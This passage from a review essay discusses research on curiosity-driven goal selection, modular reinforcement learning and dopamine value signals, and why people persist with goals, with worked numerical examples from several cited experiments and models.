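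Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found a more consistent effect of learning progress. Their volunteers explored several environments that contained learnable but noisy sequences of events. They stayed longer where they were making more progress. When they moved, both the progress they expected to make and how new the environment looked influenced where they went.

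### Progress before the first success

A person trying every combination on a bicycle lock has no success until the lock opens, but each failed attempt rules out one combination. Molinaro and colleagues call this progress latent because the learner has to infer it from knowledge of the task and memory of what they have tried.

They tested its influence with a game about brewing potions. The 175 undergraduates each played 144 trials. On each trial, they chose one of six potions and then tried a sequence of ingredients. If the sequence was right, the flask filled. Some potions needed two ingredients, with 12 possible sequences, and others needed four, with 24. Nobody paid the students for learning recipes or told them that a test would follow.

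Despite its name, latent progress falls as the student tries more sequences, because the formula gives the share still untried. After nine different failures on a two-ingredient potion, latent progress is 1 − 9/12, or 0.25, while ordinary progress is still zero. Latent progress drops to zero once the student finds the recipe.

Molinaro and colleagues compared five models of how students chose potions. All five included current performance, and some added ordinary progress, latent progress or a preference for potions with related recipes. The model with performance and latent progress best explained the choices of about 63 per cent of the students, and the one with ordinary progress those of about 12 per cent. According to the model that fitted the most students, they typically favoured potions that they were still failing to make and for which few sequences remained. The model needs both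 preferences because a solved potion has the lowest possible latent score. Students guided by that score alone would keep returning to the solved potion, and only the preference for low performance leads them to choose another.

One alternative explanation is stubbornness. A student who sticks with one potion until it works will appear to favour potions with few sequences left, because repeated attempts use up the sequences. The researchers checked this by adding a tendency to repeat the previous choice, which improved the fit but did not change the conclusions.

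Some students who had learned every recipe then went through the potions again, apparently to keep the recipes in memory. Unless people also respond to the prospect of forgetting, learning progress explains this poorly, because they can make no more progress on a recipe they already know. The behaviour is even harder to explain if people simply repeat what works. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave a text version of the game to five language models. Two of them, GPT-5 and Qwen3, did tend to find a recipe and repeat it. They succeeded more often than people while they could choose the potion, but did worse on the final test of all six. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly every recipe and rotated through them, much as people did. Only eight of the 175 students kept to a few potions they could already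 make.

### The pull of the unfamiliar

If people follow learning progress, they should lose interest in a place once they find that it is random. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. Their 57 volunteers moved through a network of 58 images by clicking one of three discs under each. Reaching one of three further images ended the round and paid 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs, and the task was to do this five times. One disc led off the route into a set of 50 images that paid nothing. There, two of the three discs moved the volunteer to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back out.

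The researchers made two of the paying images so hard to reach that everyone found the same one. For some people it was worth 2 francs, so they knew there was something better to look for. They kept exploring the random images, and their searches were no shorter in the fifth round than in the second. More surprisingly, some of the people who had already found the 4-franc image also kept going back, although nothing could pay more. They were not simply lost, since 30 of the 57 could afterwards correctly reconstruct the whole path to the paying image.

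Modirshanechi and colleagues compared models that added different internal rewards to the money. One rewarded novelty, or seeing images the person had rarely seen. Another rewarded information gain, the amount by which a step changed the person's mental map, which fades as the map becomes accurate. A third rewarded surprise. Novelty fitted best in every group, and the researchers expect it to fit better than other signals that fade with experience, including measures of progress. With 50 images, there is nearly always one that a person has seen less often than the rest, so novelty can keep attracting people long after they have nothing useful to learn.

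This is a problem for the claim that progress protects people from pointless pursuits, and it is consistent with Ten and colleagues' volunteers spending time on the random monsters. But the researchers had set the goal of finding money, so the experiment shows how people search while pursuing a goal, which may differ from how they choose one. The winning model has around 30 parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of the data that may not reflect the mental process.

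Both signals may be at work, and their influence may depend on the task. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents with six kinds of internal reward in many artificial environments. Information gain was usually best for discovering every part of an environment and learning how it worked, while novelty was best for continuing to visit all of it evenly. The ranking varied considerably between environments. If evolution or experience tunes curiosity to the environment, we should expect experiments in different environments to favour different signals.

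### Goals that turn out better than expected

Gershman asks what a good rule for choosing goals would have to do. It should lead the agent to pursue a wide range of goals rather than cycle among a few. It should favour goals the agent can reach now and drop them soon after success. It should reuse calculations that the lower-level learner already makes. It should work much the same whether the designer treats something like hunger as part of the agent or part of the environment. It should also be hard to cheat, because an agent that can choose its own rewards could otherwise choose to find every outcome rewarding.

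Maximising value fails at the start, because the agent would keep repeating the nearest goal it could reach. Gershman proposes expected prediction error instead, which takes the discounted sum that defines value and puts a prediction error in the place of each reward:

U = δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

This is an average over the ways the future might go. Each δₜ is the usual temporal-difference error, rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ), where V̂ is the learner's estimate of value. Every estimate except the first appears in the sum twice, with opposite signs. V̂(s₁), for example, enters the first error multiplied by γ. It enters the second error with a minus sign, and the sum multiplies that error by γ as well, so the two terms cancel. What remains is the discounted sum of the rewards, minus the estimate the learner started with. On average the rewards add up to the true value V, which is what the learner will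 actually gain by behaving as it does, so

U = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

Suppose a goal is two steps away and the discount factor is 0.9. The learner estimates the value as 0.5 at the start and 0.6 halfway. The first step gives an error of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04. The second brings a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, so its error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The discounted total is 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.4. This equals the gap between the true value at the start, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the learner's estimate of 0.5. A different estimate for the halfway point would change both errors but not their discounted total. This result holds only if the estimates stay fixed, or nearly so, while the learner adds up the errors.

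The table applies the rule to four imaginary goals. Its last column uses a variant that gives weight α to value itself, so the score is V − (1 − α)V̂.

| Goal | True value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error | Score with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrated | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.18 |

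A learner that maximised value would repeat the mastered goal forever. A learner that maximises expected prediction error chooses the promising goal, then moves on as its estimate of that goal's value improves and the expected error falls to zero. A learner using expected prediction error alone can't choose between a mastered goal and an impossible one, but one using the variant can. If α rises above 0.75, the mastered goal scores highest again.

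Under this rule, an agent would not benefit from cheating by making everything rewarding, because its estimates would rise to match and the errors would disappear. Once the agent has chosen a goal, the starting estimate is fixed, so it maximises expected error by maximising value. The same rule can therefore serve both levels, and an agent can pursue an arbitrary goal efficiently.

But the table contains true values, which the learner does not have. If it knew that the promising goal was worth 0.8, it would raise its estimate to 0.8 and the goal would lose its attraction. A learner that makes the best use of its information should expect an average error of zero from every goal. It needs some other clue that a goal will go better than it currently estimates, such as a memory that new instruments have usually turned out easier than they looked. Gershman recognises that the upper learner has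 to anticipate positive errors, and says that the framework is not yet a complete algorithm. Colas and colleagues mention an earlier agent that chose goals by its progress in reducing Bellman errors, which are closely related to these prediction errors, and it did no better than one that chose at random.

The rule also differs from the robot arm's in how it responds to worse-than-expected performance. A runner who comes back from a knee injury will at first be slower than she expects. Her estimate is too high, so expected prediction error steers her away from running until the estimate comes down. A learner that responds to any change in performance, up or down, would practise more. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that people are more like the second learner. In one experiment they cite, exploratory responses rose from 5 per cent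 to 40 per cent within a few trials of an unannounced change in the task. Gershman argues for keeping the sign because an agent attracted to every kind of error could spend a lot of time in unpleasant places. Experiments have seldom compared the two rules on the same task, partly because, as *The Curious U* also points out, learning progress has no single agreed formula.

### Evidence from play, pleasure and avoidance

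Gershman supports the rule with findings that other researchers collected for other purposes, the most relevant of which come from studies of children's play. Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz took four- and five-year-olds into a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and some so high that the children had to jump. Most children took an easy pencil when the adults simply asked for one, but they tended to jump when the adults suggested playing a game to get one. In a similar experiment, a box of stickers stood at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Every child told to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those told to play followed the spiral.

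These children invented their own goal and pursued it sensibly, so their behavior is much better evidence about goal selection than an experiment with a fixed menu of goals. Gershman suggests that jumping attracted them because its outcome was less predictable and taught them more about what they could do. Learning progress, novelty, or simply the fun of jumping would explain the attraction equally well. Nobody asked the children how high they expected to reach, so we can't tell whether they chose goals that would exceed their expectations.

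Adults can choose goals just as arbitrarily. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, who held the record for visiting the most pubs, with 46,495. Masters pursued a strange goal efficiently, but a theory of positive surprise has trouble explaining why he kept going, since the later pubs can't have surprised him much.

The second kind of evidence is hedonic adaptation, the tendency for pleasures to fade. In one study, lottery winners were not generally happier than other people. In a gambling experiment, people's momentary happiness depended strongly on recent prediction errors. If prediction errors feel good in themselves, people might well choose goals to get more of them. But these studies measured how people felt after an outcome and did not measure which goals they chose next.

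Gershman also cites the finding that people prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is smaller, arguing that rising value produces a steady series of positive prediction errors. This is hard to reconcile with the derivation, in which the intermediate errors cancel. If both sequences start from the same estimate, people should prefer the one with the larger discounted total, whatever its shape. The rule can explain the preference for rising payments only if people begin by underestimating rising sequences in particular.

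The third kind concerns information. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate the danger and to avoid genetic testing. An agent that maximised expected prediction error would do the same, since news tends to disappoint someone who is too optimistic. But pigeons will give up half their food for a light that tells them early whether food is coming. Gershman explains this by supposing that the pigeons are too pessimistic, so the news is good on average. Because the theory can attribute avoidance to optimism and curiosity to pessimism, it could fit almost any result unless researchers measure the learner's estimates separately. Gershman does offer one check, which is that pessimism should grow with the delay between light and food. Pigeons do make this choice mainly when the delay is long.

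No one has yet run the direct test, which Gershman lists as future work. It would need only a small change to the potion game, asking students to estimate their chance of success before each attempt. Researchers could then see whether students choose potions at which they do better than they predicted, and whether this explains their choices better than latent progress or novelty does.

### Where the candidates and the criterion come from

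An upper learner can choose only among goals that it has. Somebody who has never heard of marathons will not choose to run one, however much progress they could make at it. Colas and colleagues defined the robot arm's four kinds of goal by hand, and Molinaro and colleagues gave their students a menu of six potions. In Gershman's theory the agent can choose any state it can represent, which leaves open how it came to represent that state. Cheng and Brown's method of drawing targets from memory would cover only places the agent has already been. In the third position, recombining the parts of known games produced new games, and the upper learner might choose among those. Aenugu (2027), in *Building agency*, a thesis on how people pursue long-term goals, describes more ordinary sources, such as a friend who recommends a video game or an excellent biology teacher who makes a student want to go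 into medicine.

If a second learner sets the goals of the first, a third might set the goals of the second. Colas and colleagues suggest replacing their rule for choosing goals with another learner of the same kind, which would set its own higher-level goals. But the top learner still needs a criterion of its own, and in every existing model a researcher supplied it. For people, the obvious source is evolution, and Aenugu also traces the drive to set goals to reward structures that evolved in the brain. Gruaz and colleagues' results give some idea of what criterion might have evolved. A combination of novelty and information gain performed close to the best in all their environments, whichever of the three objectives they used to judge it.

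So the fourth position also ultimately depends on something innate, and supporters of the first could reasonably claim it as a version of their own. But while a circuit for sugar responds to one thing, a preference for progress or pleasant surprise responds to the learner's state, so a cello or a potion can trigger it as easily as food. That would explain how people come to pursue things evolution could not have prepared them for.

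It would not explain why they pursue one such thing rather than another. Suppose the woman who took up running would have improved just as quickly in a choir. If progress were the only criterion, she would have no reason to prefer the marathon. Aenugu's list of what gives a goal its value includes the reward at the end, the rewards along the way and the other goals it serves. An upper learner that took these into account would need the innate and learned values of the first two positions, and a way to weigh them against progress.

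## How the values of separate learners are combined

An upper learner choosing between a marathon and a choir would have to weigh progress against company, rest and whatever else each goal offers. A brain could do this by merging all its needs into one reward before it learns anything, as a single-learner agent does. Or it could learn a separate value for each need, as a modular agent does, and combine the values when it acts.

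Separate values stay useful when priorities change, since a thirsty agent can give more weight to the values for water. But adding the values up, the usual way of combining them, can give the wrong answer.

### Why adding separate values can mislead

In *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2025) demonstrate the error with an example involving two juices. An agent goes left or right, then makes a second choice that determines how much of each juice it gets. The amounts in the table are illustrative but give the same totals as their example. Each juice has a weight of one half, and the agent does not discount future rewards.

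| First move | Possible outcomes (juice 1, juice 2) | Sum of separate values | Best attainable total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (7, 0) or (0, 3) | ½ × 7 + ½ × 3 = 5 | ½ × 7 = 3.5 |
| Right | (0, 9) or (1, 0) | ½ × 1 + ½ × 9 = 5 | ½ × 9 = 4.5 |

The learner for juice 1 values going left at 7 because one second choice yields 7 units, and the learner for juice 2 values it at 3 because a different second choice yields 3 units. The agent can make only one of these choices, so each estimate is correct only if that learner controls the next step. Adding the estimates credits the agent with both outcomes, so left and right tie at 5, although going right is better by one unit.

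The error comes from the maximum in Q-learning, which values an action by the best that can follow it. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, and it is larger whenever no single next action is best for every learner. Summed values therefore overrate situations in which the agent could satisfy any one need but not all of them. For example, suppose a runner could spend a free weekend on either a long run or catching up on sleep. Her fitness learner would assign the weekend the full value of the run, and her rest learner would assign it the full value of the sleep. The sum would be too high because she can't do both.

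If the second option on the left gave 4 units instead of 3, the agent would no longer face a tie and would choose wrongly. The summed value of going left would be 5.5, so the agent would go left even though the best total there is still 3.5. The error does less harm when one need dominates. With the original amounts and nine-tenths of the weight on juice 1, the summed values are 6.6 for left and 1.8 for right, and the true totals are 6.3 and 0.9, so the agent correctly goes left.

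Dulberg and colleagues' modular agents did well even though they added values in this way, so how much the error harms performance must depend on the environment. The error cannot arise when a task has only one step. Mahajan and Seymour point out that several experiments with more than one kind of reward have only one step, so they cannot distinguish between the rival models.

### Learning from shared behaviour

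One solution is for each module to learn what the whole agent will actually obtain. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, give each type of reward its own prediction error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

This is the textbook error with a label i for the type of reward. The agent's overall value is a sum weighted by its current needs, m:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

The state s′ is the one the agent actually reached, and the equations don't pick out a best next action, so each Vᵢ comes to estimate how much of reward i the agent gets by behaving as it does. Because all the modules predict the results of the same behaviour, their predictions can all be correct at once. In the juice example, an agent that takes the 7 after going left and the 9 after going right will learn totals of 3.5 and 4.5. Millidge and colleagues show that if the needs never change, the weighted sum equals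 the value a single learner would have found.

Separate learners have an advantage over a single learner when needs change. In a 2013 experiment, rats learned that one lever signalled sugar water and another signalled extremely salty water, which they disliked. Researchers then injected drugs that mimic severe salt shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before tasting salt in this state. A learner that stored only an overall value would still have avoided the lever. In Reward Bases, the animal has stored how much salt to expect, and the shortage changes only the weight on that amount. This explanation assumes an innate module that tracks salt even while salt is unpleasant.

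The weakness of this method is that each estimate depends on behaviour that other needs control. Suppose only juice 1 matters for a long time. The agent takes 7 units of juice 1 after going left and 1 unit whenever it goes right, so it gets no juice 2. Its juice 2 values for both first moves gradually fall to zero. When juice 2 matters again, the agent's values at the first junction don't show that going right can lead to 9 units of it.

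Mahajan and Seymour call this interference. When they simulated learners of this kind with rapidly changing priorities, the value of one juice became corrupted while the agent pursued the other. Scaling the learning by current need helped only partly, at best. If people learned this way, a runner who spent a year caring only about her career might stop expecting anything good from the path to the park, even though the park hadn't changed.

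### A penalty that lets values combine

Mahajan and Seymour's own proposal changes what the agent maximises. They use a version of soft Q-learning, with this objective:

Gₜ = Σₖ γᵏ [rₜ₊ₖ₊₁ − τ D(π ‖ π₀)]

Gₜ is the total that the agent tries to maximise from time t onwards, and k counts steps into the future. The reward r and discount factor γ are the usual ones. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in its current state. The default policy π₀ gives the probabilities it would use without any particular reason to act, which might be equal for all actions or follow its recent habits. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from π₀, and τ sets the size of the penalty for departing. If the default is to go left or right equally often, the penalty is 0.19τ for going right 80 per cent of the time and 0.69τ for always going right.

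Because of the penalty, an agent can no longer count on making one perfect choice for free. The value of a state becomes a "soft" maximum over the actions a:

V(s) = τ log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

When τ is close to zero, this is almost the ordinary maximum. When τ is large, it approaches the average value of the actions under the default policy. What matters for combining values is that exp(V/τ) is simply a weighted average of exp(Q/τ). Averages can be added in any order, and maxima cannot. Each module can therefore learn its own soft values, and the agent can combine them with weights w that reflect its priorities and add up to 1:

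Q = τ log [w₁ exp(Q₁/τ) + w₂ exp(Q₂/τ)]

The result is exactly what a single learner would learn from rewards combined by the same formula. With the juice amounts from the table and τ = 1, going left has a combined value of about 5.6 and going right about 7.6, so the agent goes right about 88 per cent of the time.

The modules also stop interfering with one another, because each learns the value of its own best behaviour whatever the agent is doing. Mahajan and Seymour tested this in a grid of four rooms with three goals, where the goal that mattered changed every 1,000 attempts. The soft learner adapted fastest and collected the most reward. Since the agent pursued one goal at a time, the simulation mainly tested interference, not the combination rule.

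The rule is exact only if the modules share a default policy and the same costs along the way, and differ only in the rewards at the end. The agent's actions must also have deterministic results, and it must not discount, because otherwise the exponentials don't sum as the rule requires. The juice example meets these conditions, but the case of a hungry animal in a changing environment does not.

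For a theory of needs, the most important condition is that the rewards themselves combine by a soft maximum. If the choice is between 9 units of one juice with none of the other and 5 units of each, a plain average scores the balanced pair higher, by 5 to 4.5. The soft formula with τ = 1 scores the lopsided pair higher, by about 8.3 to 5, which is a strange preference for an animal that needs both food and water. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that their formula optimises something other than a weighted sum, and suggest that it may explain why irrelevant needs can inhibit one another. An agent can also average the soft values, and the error then has a proven limit. In the juice example the averages are 4.33 for left and 4.46 for right, so the agent only slightly prefers right, the correct choice.

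The soft formula also does poorly on one set of human data. In a trading game by Tomov, Schulz and Gershman, players made two choices to reach a bundle of three resources, whose prices changed from round to round. After 100 rounds with four sets of prices, the players faced a new set. Their choices were best explained by a model in which they recalled earlier solutions and checked which would pay most at the new prices. When Mahajan and Seymour applied their own model to the game, it favoured a different destination. This mismatch is only moderate evidence against the formula, because the players were explicitly told to maximise a weighted sum and about 40 per cent of them were excluded for not learning the game well enough.

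### Dopamine signals that differ

The dopamine cells that favour food or drink, which gave the second position some support, were found in recordings of 19 cells from one monkey. Millidge and colleagues knew of no other published recordings in which single cells responded to cues for clearly different rewards. The monkey saw one of five images, each predicting a certain amount of juice or banana. Its earlier choices had shown how much it liked each amount.

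Across cells, responses to the cues for the most juice and the most banana, the monkey's two favourite outcomes, were uncorrelated. If the cells shared a single error, every cell would have responded strongly to both cues. One cell fired less than usual after the cue for the most banana, as expected if it tracked only liquid. In 7 of the 19 cells, the response depended significantly on the type of reward as well as on how much the monkey liked it.

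Most of the cells responded to a mixture of the two types, so these data do not support a model in which each need has its own set of dopamine cells. But mixed responses may be enough to learn separate values, because a simulated network with random connections between dopamine cells and the striatum, their main target, still learned them correctly. Fruit flies come closer to having a separate set for each need, with different dopamine cells for sugar, water, courtship and harm.

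Dopamine signals also differ between the brain regions that receive them. In mice exploring an unfamiliar object, dopamine in the tail of the striatum rises when the animal retreats but not when it approaches. Other experiments on the same region have found action prediction errors, which measure how unusual an action is for the animal in that situation. Mahajan and Seymour try to explain both findings. They simulate the retreats by combining two sets of values, one fearful and one neutral, weighted by a changing belief about danger. In their model, the action signal is the penalty for leaving the default policy, and this penalty shrinks as behaviour becomes habitual. They also mention recent evidence that the two signals come from genetically different groups of cells, in which case the brain may not need one formula for both.

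An agent with only one learner can have a dopamine response that changes with need, so such a response is not enough to show that a need has its own learner. Rats that are short of sodium, for example, have a larger dopamine response to its taste. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) reproduced this in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, using a single reward signal calculated from the reduction in the shortage that the taste predicted. Their simulated rats had only one need, so the model cannot show how needs combine.

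Other results suggest that animals do not learn equally about everything at all times, contrary to the predictions of both soft Q-learning and the basic form of Reward Bases. When animals first encountered a food cue while full, their later dopamine responses showed little sign that they had learned what it meant. Millidge and colleagues therefore offer a second version of Reward Bases in which current need scales the prediction error. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that their model cannot explain the finding.

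### The dispute over a common currency

A single learner needs to put all its rewards on one scale before it learns, and a modular agent needs a common scale when it adds its modules' values. Many neuroscientists think the brain has such a scale, which they call a common currency. The theoretical reason, given in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, is that choices can be internally consistent only if they reflect a single scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reviews the supporting evidence from brain imaging. The same areas, including the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex just above the eyes, respond to amounts of money, pleasant smells and attractive faces. In one study, activity in part of this system tracked the rate at which people traded money for looking at faces.

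Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that these signals are a currency. By "value" they mean a number for how much a single item, such as an orange, is worth, regardless of what else is available. This is closer to reward than to value in reinforcement learning. Their main objection is that experimenters infer an item's value from people's or animals' choices, so anything that influences choice, such as attention or readiness to act, will correlate with value.

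The value signals also tend to depend on which other options are present. In the experiment that first reported value cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, the cells responded weakly to option B when it appeared with a better option A, and strongly to B when it appeared with a worse option C. Such a signal reflects a preference that results from comparing the options, but a common currency would have to be available before that comparison.

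Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test of whether cells represent amounts on a common scale. If they do, two cues that each predict 0.1 millilitres of juice should together produce the same response as one cue that predicts 0.2 millilitres, even the first time the animal sees the pair. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

An agent can also learn to choose well without storing the value of each option, by strengthening actions that turn out better than expected and weakening those that turn out worse. Given four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, such a learner may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes one of the best actions but has no record of what the others are worth. People sometimes choose as if they had learned this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, volunteers learned which of two options brought rewards more often and,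 separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When later offered the worse of the rewarding options against the better of the punishing ones, the volunteers tended to pick the punishing one, which had been the right answer in its own pair.

Interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex has not settled the dispute. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, defend a role for the region. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, stimulating the region can bias choices, but damaging or inactivating it has had conflicting effects, and value signals also occur in several other regions. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports one of the negative results.

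Defenders of a common currency can reply that an agent must still choose one action. Mahajan and Seymour emphasise how varied dopamine signals are, but still hold that choice requires a single final quantity. Hayden and Niv can largely accept this, since a comparison can select an option without assigning a lasting value to either. For example, somebody looking for a flat might compare the rents and consider size only if the rents are similar.

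That defence works for choice in general but does not help a model that adds values, because addition needs actual amounts. Hayden and Niv's argument is therefore as much a problem for Reward Bases as for a single learner. They concede that the brain can work out values when it has to, so the remaining dispute is about how often it does.

### Separate rewards in a virtual room

*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to fit a modular model to natural human movement. In the study, 25 students walked across a real room while wearing a headset that showed a virtual one. A grey path led to the exit, with blue spheres and red cubes scattered around it. Depending on the instructions, the students had to follow the path only, follow it and avoid the cubes, follow it and collect the spheres, or do all three. They were not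 paid, but a fanfare or a buzzer sounded at each collision relevant to their task.

The model has one module each for the path, the cubes and the spheres. Each module has its own reward r and discount factor γ, and an object d steps away contributes r × γᵈ to the value of moving towards it. The model adds up the contributions of all the objects and favours the direction with the highest total. Zhang and colleagues estimated the rewards and discount factors that made each student's movements most likely. They used three of a student's walks to predict the fourth, which had a new layout.

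The estimated rewards changed sensibly with the instructions and carried over from one task to another. The researchers combined the estimates for cubes from the second task with those for spheres from the third, and averaged the two tasks' estimates for the path. This gave relative rewards of 0.18 for spheres, 0.42 for cubes and 0.41 for the path, compared with 0.18, 0.42 and 0.40 when they fitted the fourth task directly. The discount factors matched almost as well, at roughly 0.77, 0.68 and 0.93. The model's predicted directions were wrong by 18 to 28 degrees on average, depending on the task, compared with 51 to 60 degrees for the one non-modular alternative.

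A single learner might still have fitted as well. The rival model had a fixed discount factor, and it may have failed because it had to estimate rewards across a very large number of possible situations from only about 100 data points per walk. A fairer rival would combine the same three rewards into one and plan a route through the whole room. The three estimated rewards could just as well be three terms in a single reward function. The experiment also measured how people steered, not how they learned, so it provides little evidence about whether they learned the three values separately.

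The separate discount factors seem to be better evidence for separate learners, because a standard single learner has only one. They improved the predictions very little in the simpler tasks, but more when students did all three tasks at once. In the task with cubes, a modular model with every discount factor fixed at 0.99 was wrong by 27.6 degrees, compared with 27.4 for the full model. When students did all three tasks, the errors were 31.6 and 27.7 degrees.

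Even that difference may reflect how the model values objects. The formula r × γᵈ assumes, for every object at once, that the person will walk straight to it, much as each juice learner assumes it will control the next step. For a cube, this means assuming a collision. A low discount factor for cubes could compensate for this, since a person who can step round a cube later has no reason to worry about it from across the room. A single learner that planned the whole route would also ignore distant cubes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the modules by hand and that other ways of combining them might explain the behaviour better.

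A two-step choice like the one between juices would better distinguish the models. People would learn about each reward in separate sessions and then choose when both are available. Those who add their separate values should be indifferent between left and right, while those who combine them correctly should go right. Researchers could then make one reward worthless for a long period before restoring its value, to see whether people had forgotten where to find it. The task would have to be too complicated to plan through, since anyone who could keep all four outcomes in mind would pick the best.

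## Why people keep or drop a goal

People often keep a goal after another one becomes better, although an agent that can value each of its goals should switch immediately. For example, runners finish races on bad injuries, and shoppers stay in a slow queue while the next one moves. The usual explanation is that people give weight to sunk costs, the time or money they have already spent and can't recover, but recent experiments suggest that this is only part of the reason.

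### A game in which leaving costs nothing

Aenugu and O’Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, tested people with a game in which the goals are to complete suits of tokens: cats, hats and cars. On each round, players turn over a card for one suit, which may yield a token. Seven tokens complete a suit and earn 10 points towards a cash bonus, while an incomplete suit earns nothing. Players keep their tokens when they switch suits, so someone who leaves the cats at five tokens still has all five on returning. This limits the influence of sunk costs.

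The chance of a token changed every 30 rounds. In one 30-round block, cat cards might yield a token 80 per cent of the time and the other cards 20 per cent. In the next block, hats might be the best suit. Players knew when a new block began and that one suit would be better than the others, but they had to find out which.

Suppose the odds change in this way when a player has five cats and two hats. The two missing cats will now take ten rounds on average, and the five missing hats just over six, so the player should switch to hats. A player with six cats should keep collecting cats, because the last one will take only five rounds on average. Some persistence with a nearly complete suit is therefore sensible.

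Aenugu and O'Doherty built a "prospective agent" to test whether people stuck with a suit more than was sensible. The agent estimates each suit's current odds from experience, works out how long the suit will take to complete, and favours the one it can finish soonest. In about 40 per cent of rounds, the agent did not choose the suit with the most tokens. In those rounds, people chose the suit with the most tokens more often than the one the agent chose. People did respond to the odds, choosing the suit with the best odds more often when the split was 80 to 20 than when it was 60 to 40, but they completed fewer suits than the agent. The 44 players in the first experiment did only slightly better than a program that always worked on the suit with the most tokens, and the 49 in the second did not clearly beat it.

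A dislike of switching cannot fully explain why players favoured their fullest suit. It would also make them stay with a new suit after switching, but players who left their fullest suit tended to go back to it. Not knowing the odds cannot fully explain the preference either. In a third experiment, 67 players learned at the start of each block how large the gap between the suits was, but not which suit was best. They completed more suits than the players in the first experiment, but still favoured the fullest suit more than the prospective agent did.

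### Momentum as the value of a goal

Aenugu and O'Doherty propose that people value a goal by its momentum, which is the progress they have made multiplied by their current speed. The value Q of a suit is

Q = v × m + b

where m is the fraction of its tokens the player has collected, v is a learned estimate of speed, and b is a bias that allows the value to change even when the player has no tokens. After each round, a prediction error updates v and b:

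δ = γQ′ − Q

v ← v + αδm

b ← b + αδ

Q′ is the value after the round, γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. The error has no separate reward term, so it depends only on how the goal's value has changed.

Momentum lasts in the model because one failure only slightly lowers the value of a nearly complete suit. Every suit starts with a speed of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1. If those figures still hold when a player has six of seven cats, the cats have a value of 0.5 × 6/7 + 0.1, or about 0.53, while a suit with no tokens has a value of only 0.1. If the odds then change and a cat card fails, the error is about −0.05 and the value of the cats falls to 0.49. This assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.4, which Aenugu and O'Doherty used in one of their simulations. The cats would have to fail 24 times in a row before the empty suit had a higher value, and a block lasts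 only 30 rounds. The model's choices are partly random, so it would try the other suit sooner than that, but it would keep returning to the cats.

The researchers compared this model with several alternatives. One was the prospective agent with its learning rate and discounting adjusted to each player, in case people were slow to learn or impatient. A hybrid model combined the prospective agent's values with a preference for the fullest suit, and a "persistence" model learned which suit was yielding the most reward and kept choosing it. All the models, including the momentum model, included a tendency to repeat goals the player had often chosen before, so accumulated habit or sunk costs alone could not explain an advantage for the momentum model.

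The momentum model fitted players' choices best overall in every experiment, but not for every player. It did better than the persistence model for 72 per cent of players in the first experiment and 58 per cent in the third, where players knew the size of the gap. In the third experiment, the players whom the persistence model fitted better completed more suits. Information about the odds apparently led some players to a better strategy.

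When every suit needs seven tokens, the prospective and hybrid models can produce similar behaviour to the momentum model. The fourth experiment, with 39 players, distinguished between them by requiring four cats, six hats or eight cars. A player with two cats and six cars is two tokens short of either suit, but has completed half of the cat suit and three-quarters of the car suit. The prospective and hybrid models use the number of tokens still missing, and when fitted to the players' choices, both predicted a general preference for the cat suit, which needed the fewest tokens. The players showed no such preference, and the momentum model did not predict one, although it also failed to reproduce their reluctance to collect hats when the odds were similar.

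This is good evidence that people judge progress as a fraction of the whole. It is weaker evidence that they multiply that fraction by a speed, because none of the rival models combined fractional progress with a realistic forecast. A model that did might have fitted the data equally well.

Momentum may also be a reasonable shortcut, because the player only has to track past progress and does not need to forecast. In simulations, a momentum agent did almost as well as the prospective one when the odds drifted gradually, and fell behind only when they changed abruptly. A runner's fitness usually changes gradually, so a runner who judges her marathon plan by its momentum will seldom make a serious mistake unless something sudden happens, such as a torn ligament.

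### Attention to the current goal

In the task used in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024), players fill a net with octopus, crab or fish and earn money only for a full net. Each trial offers some of each, but the net can hold only one kind, so a player who changes goals by switching to another kind loses everything in it. The offers drift from trial to trial and sometimes jump. A player may therefore have reason to switch because offers of the current kind have collapsed, which Holton and colleagues call frustration, or because another kind has become plentiful, which they call temptation.

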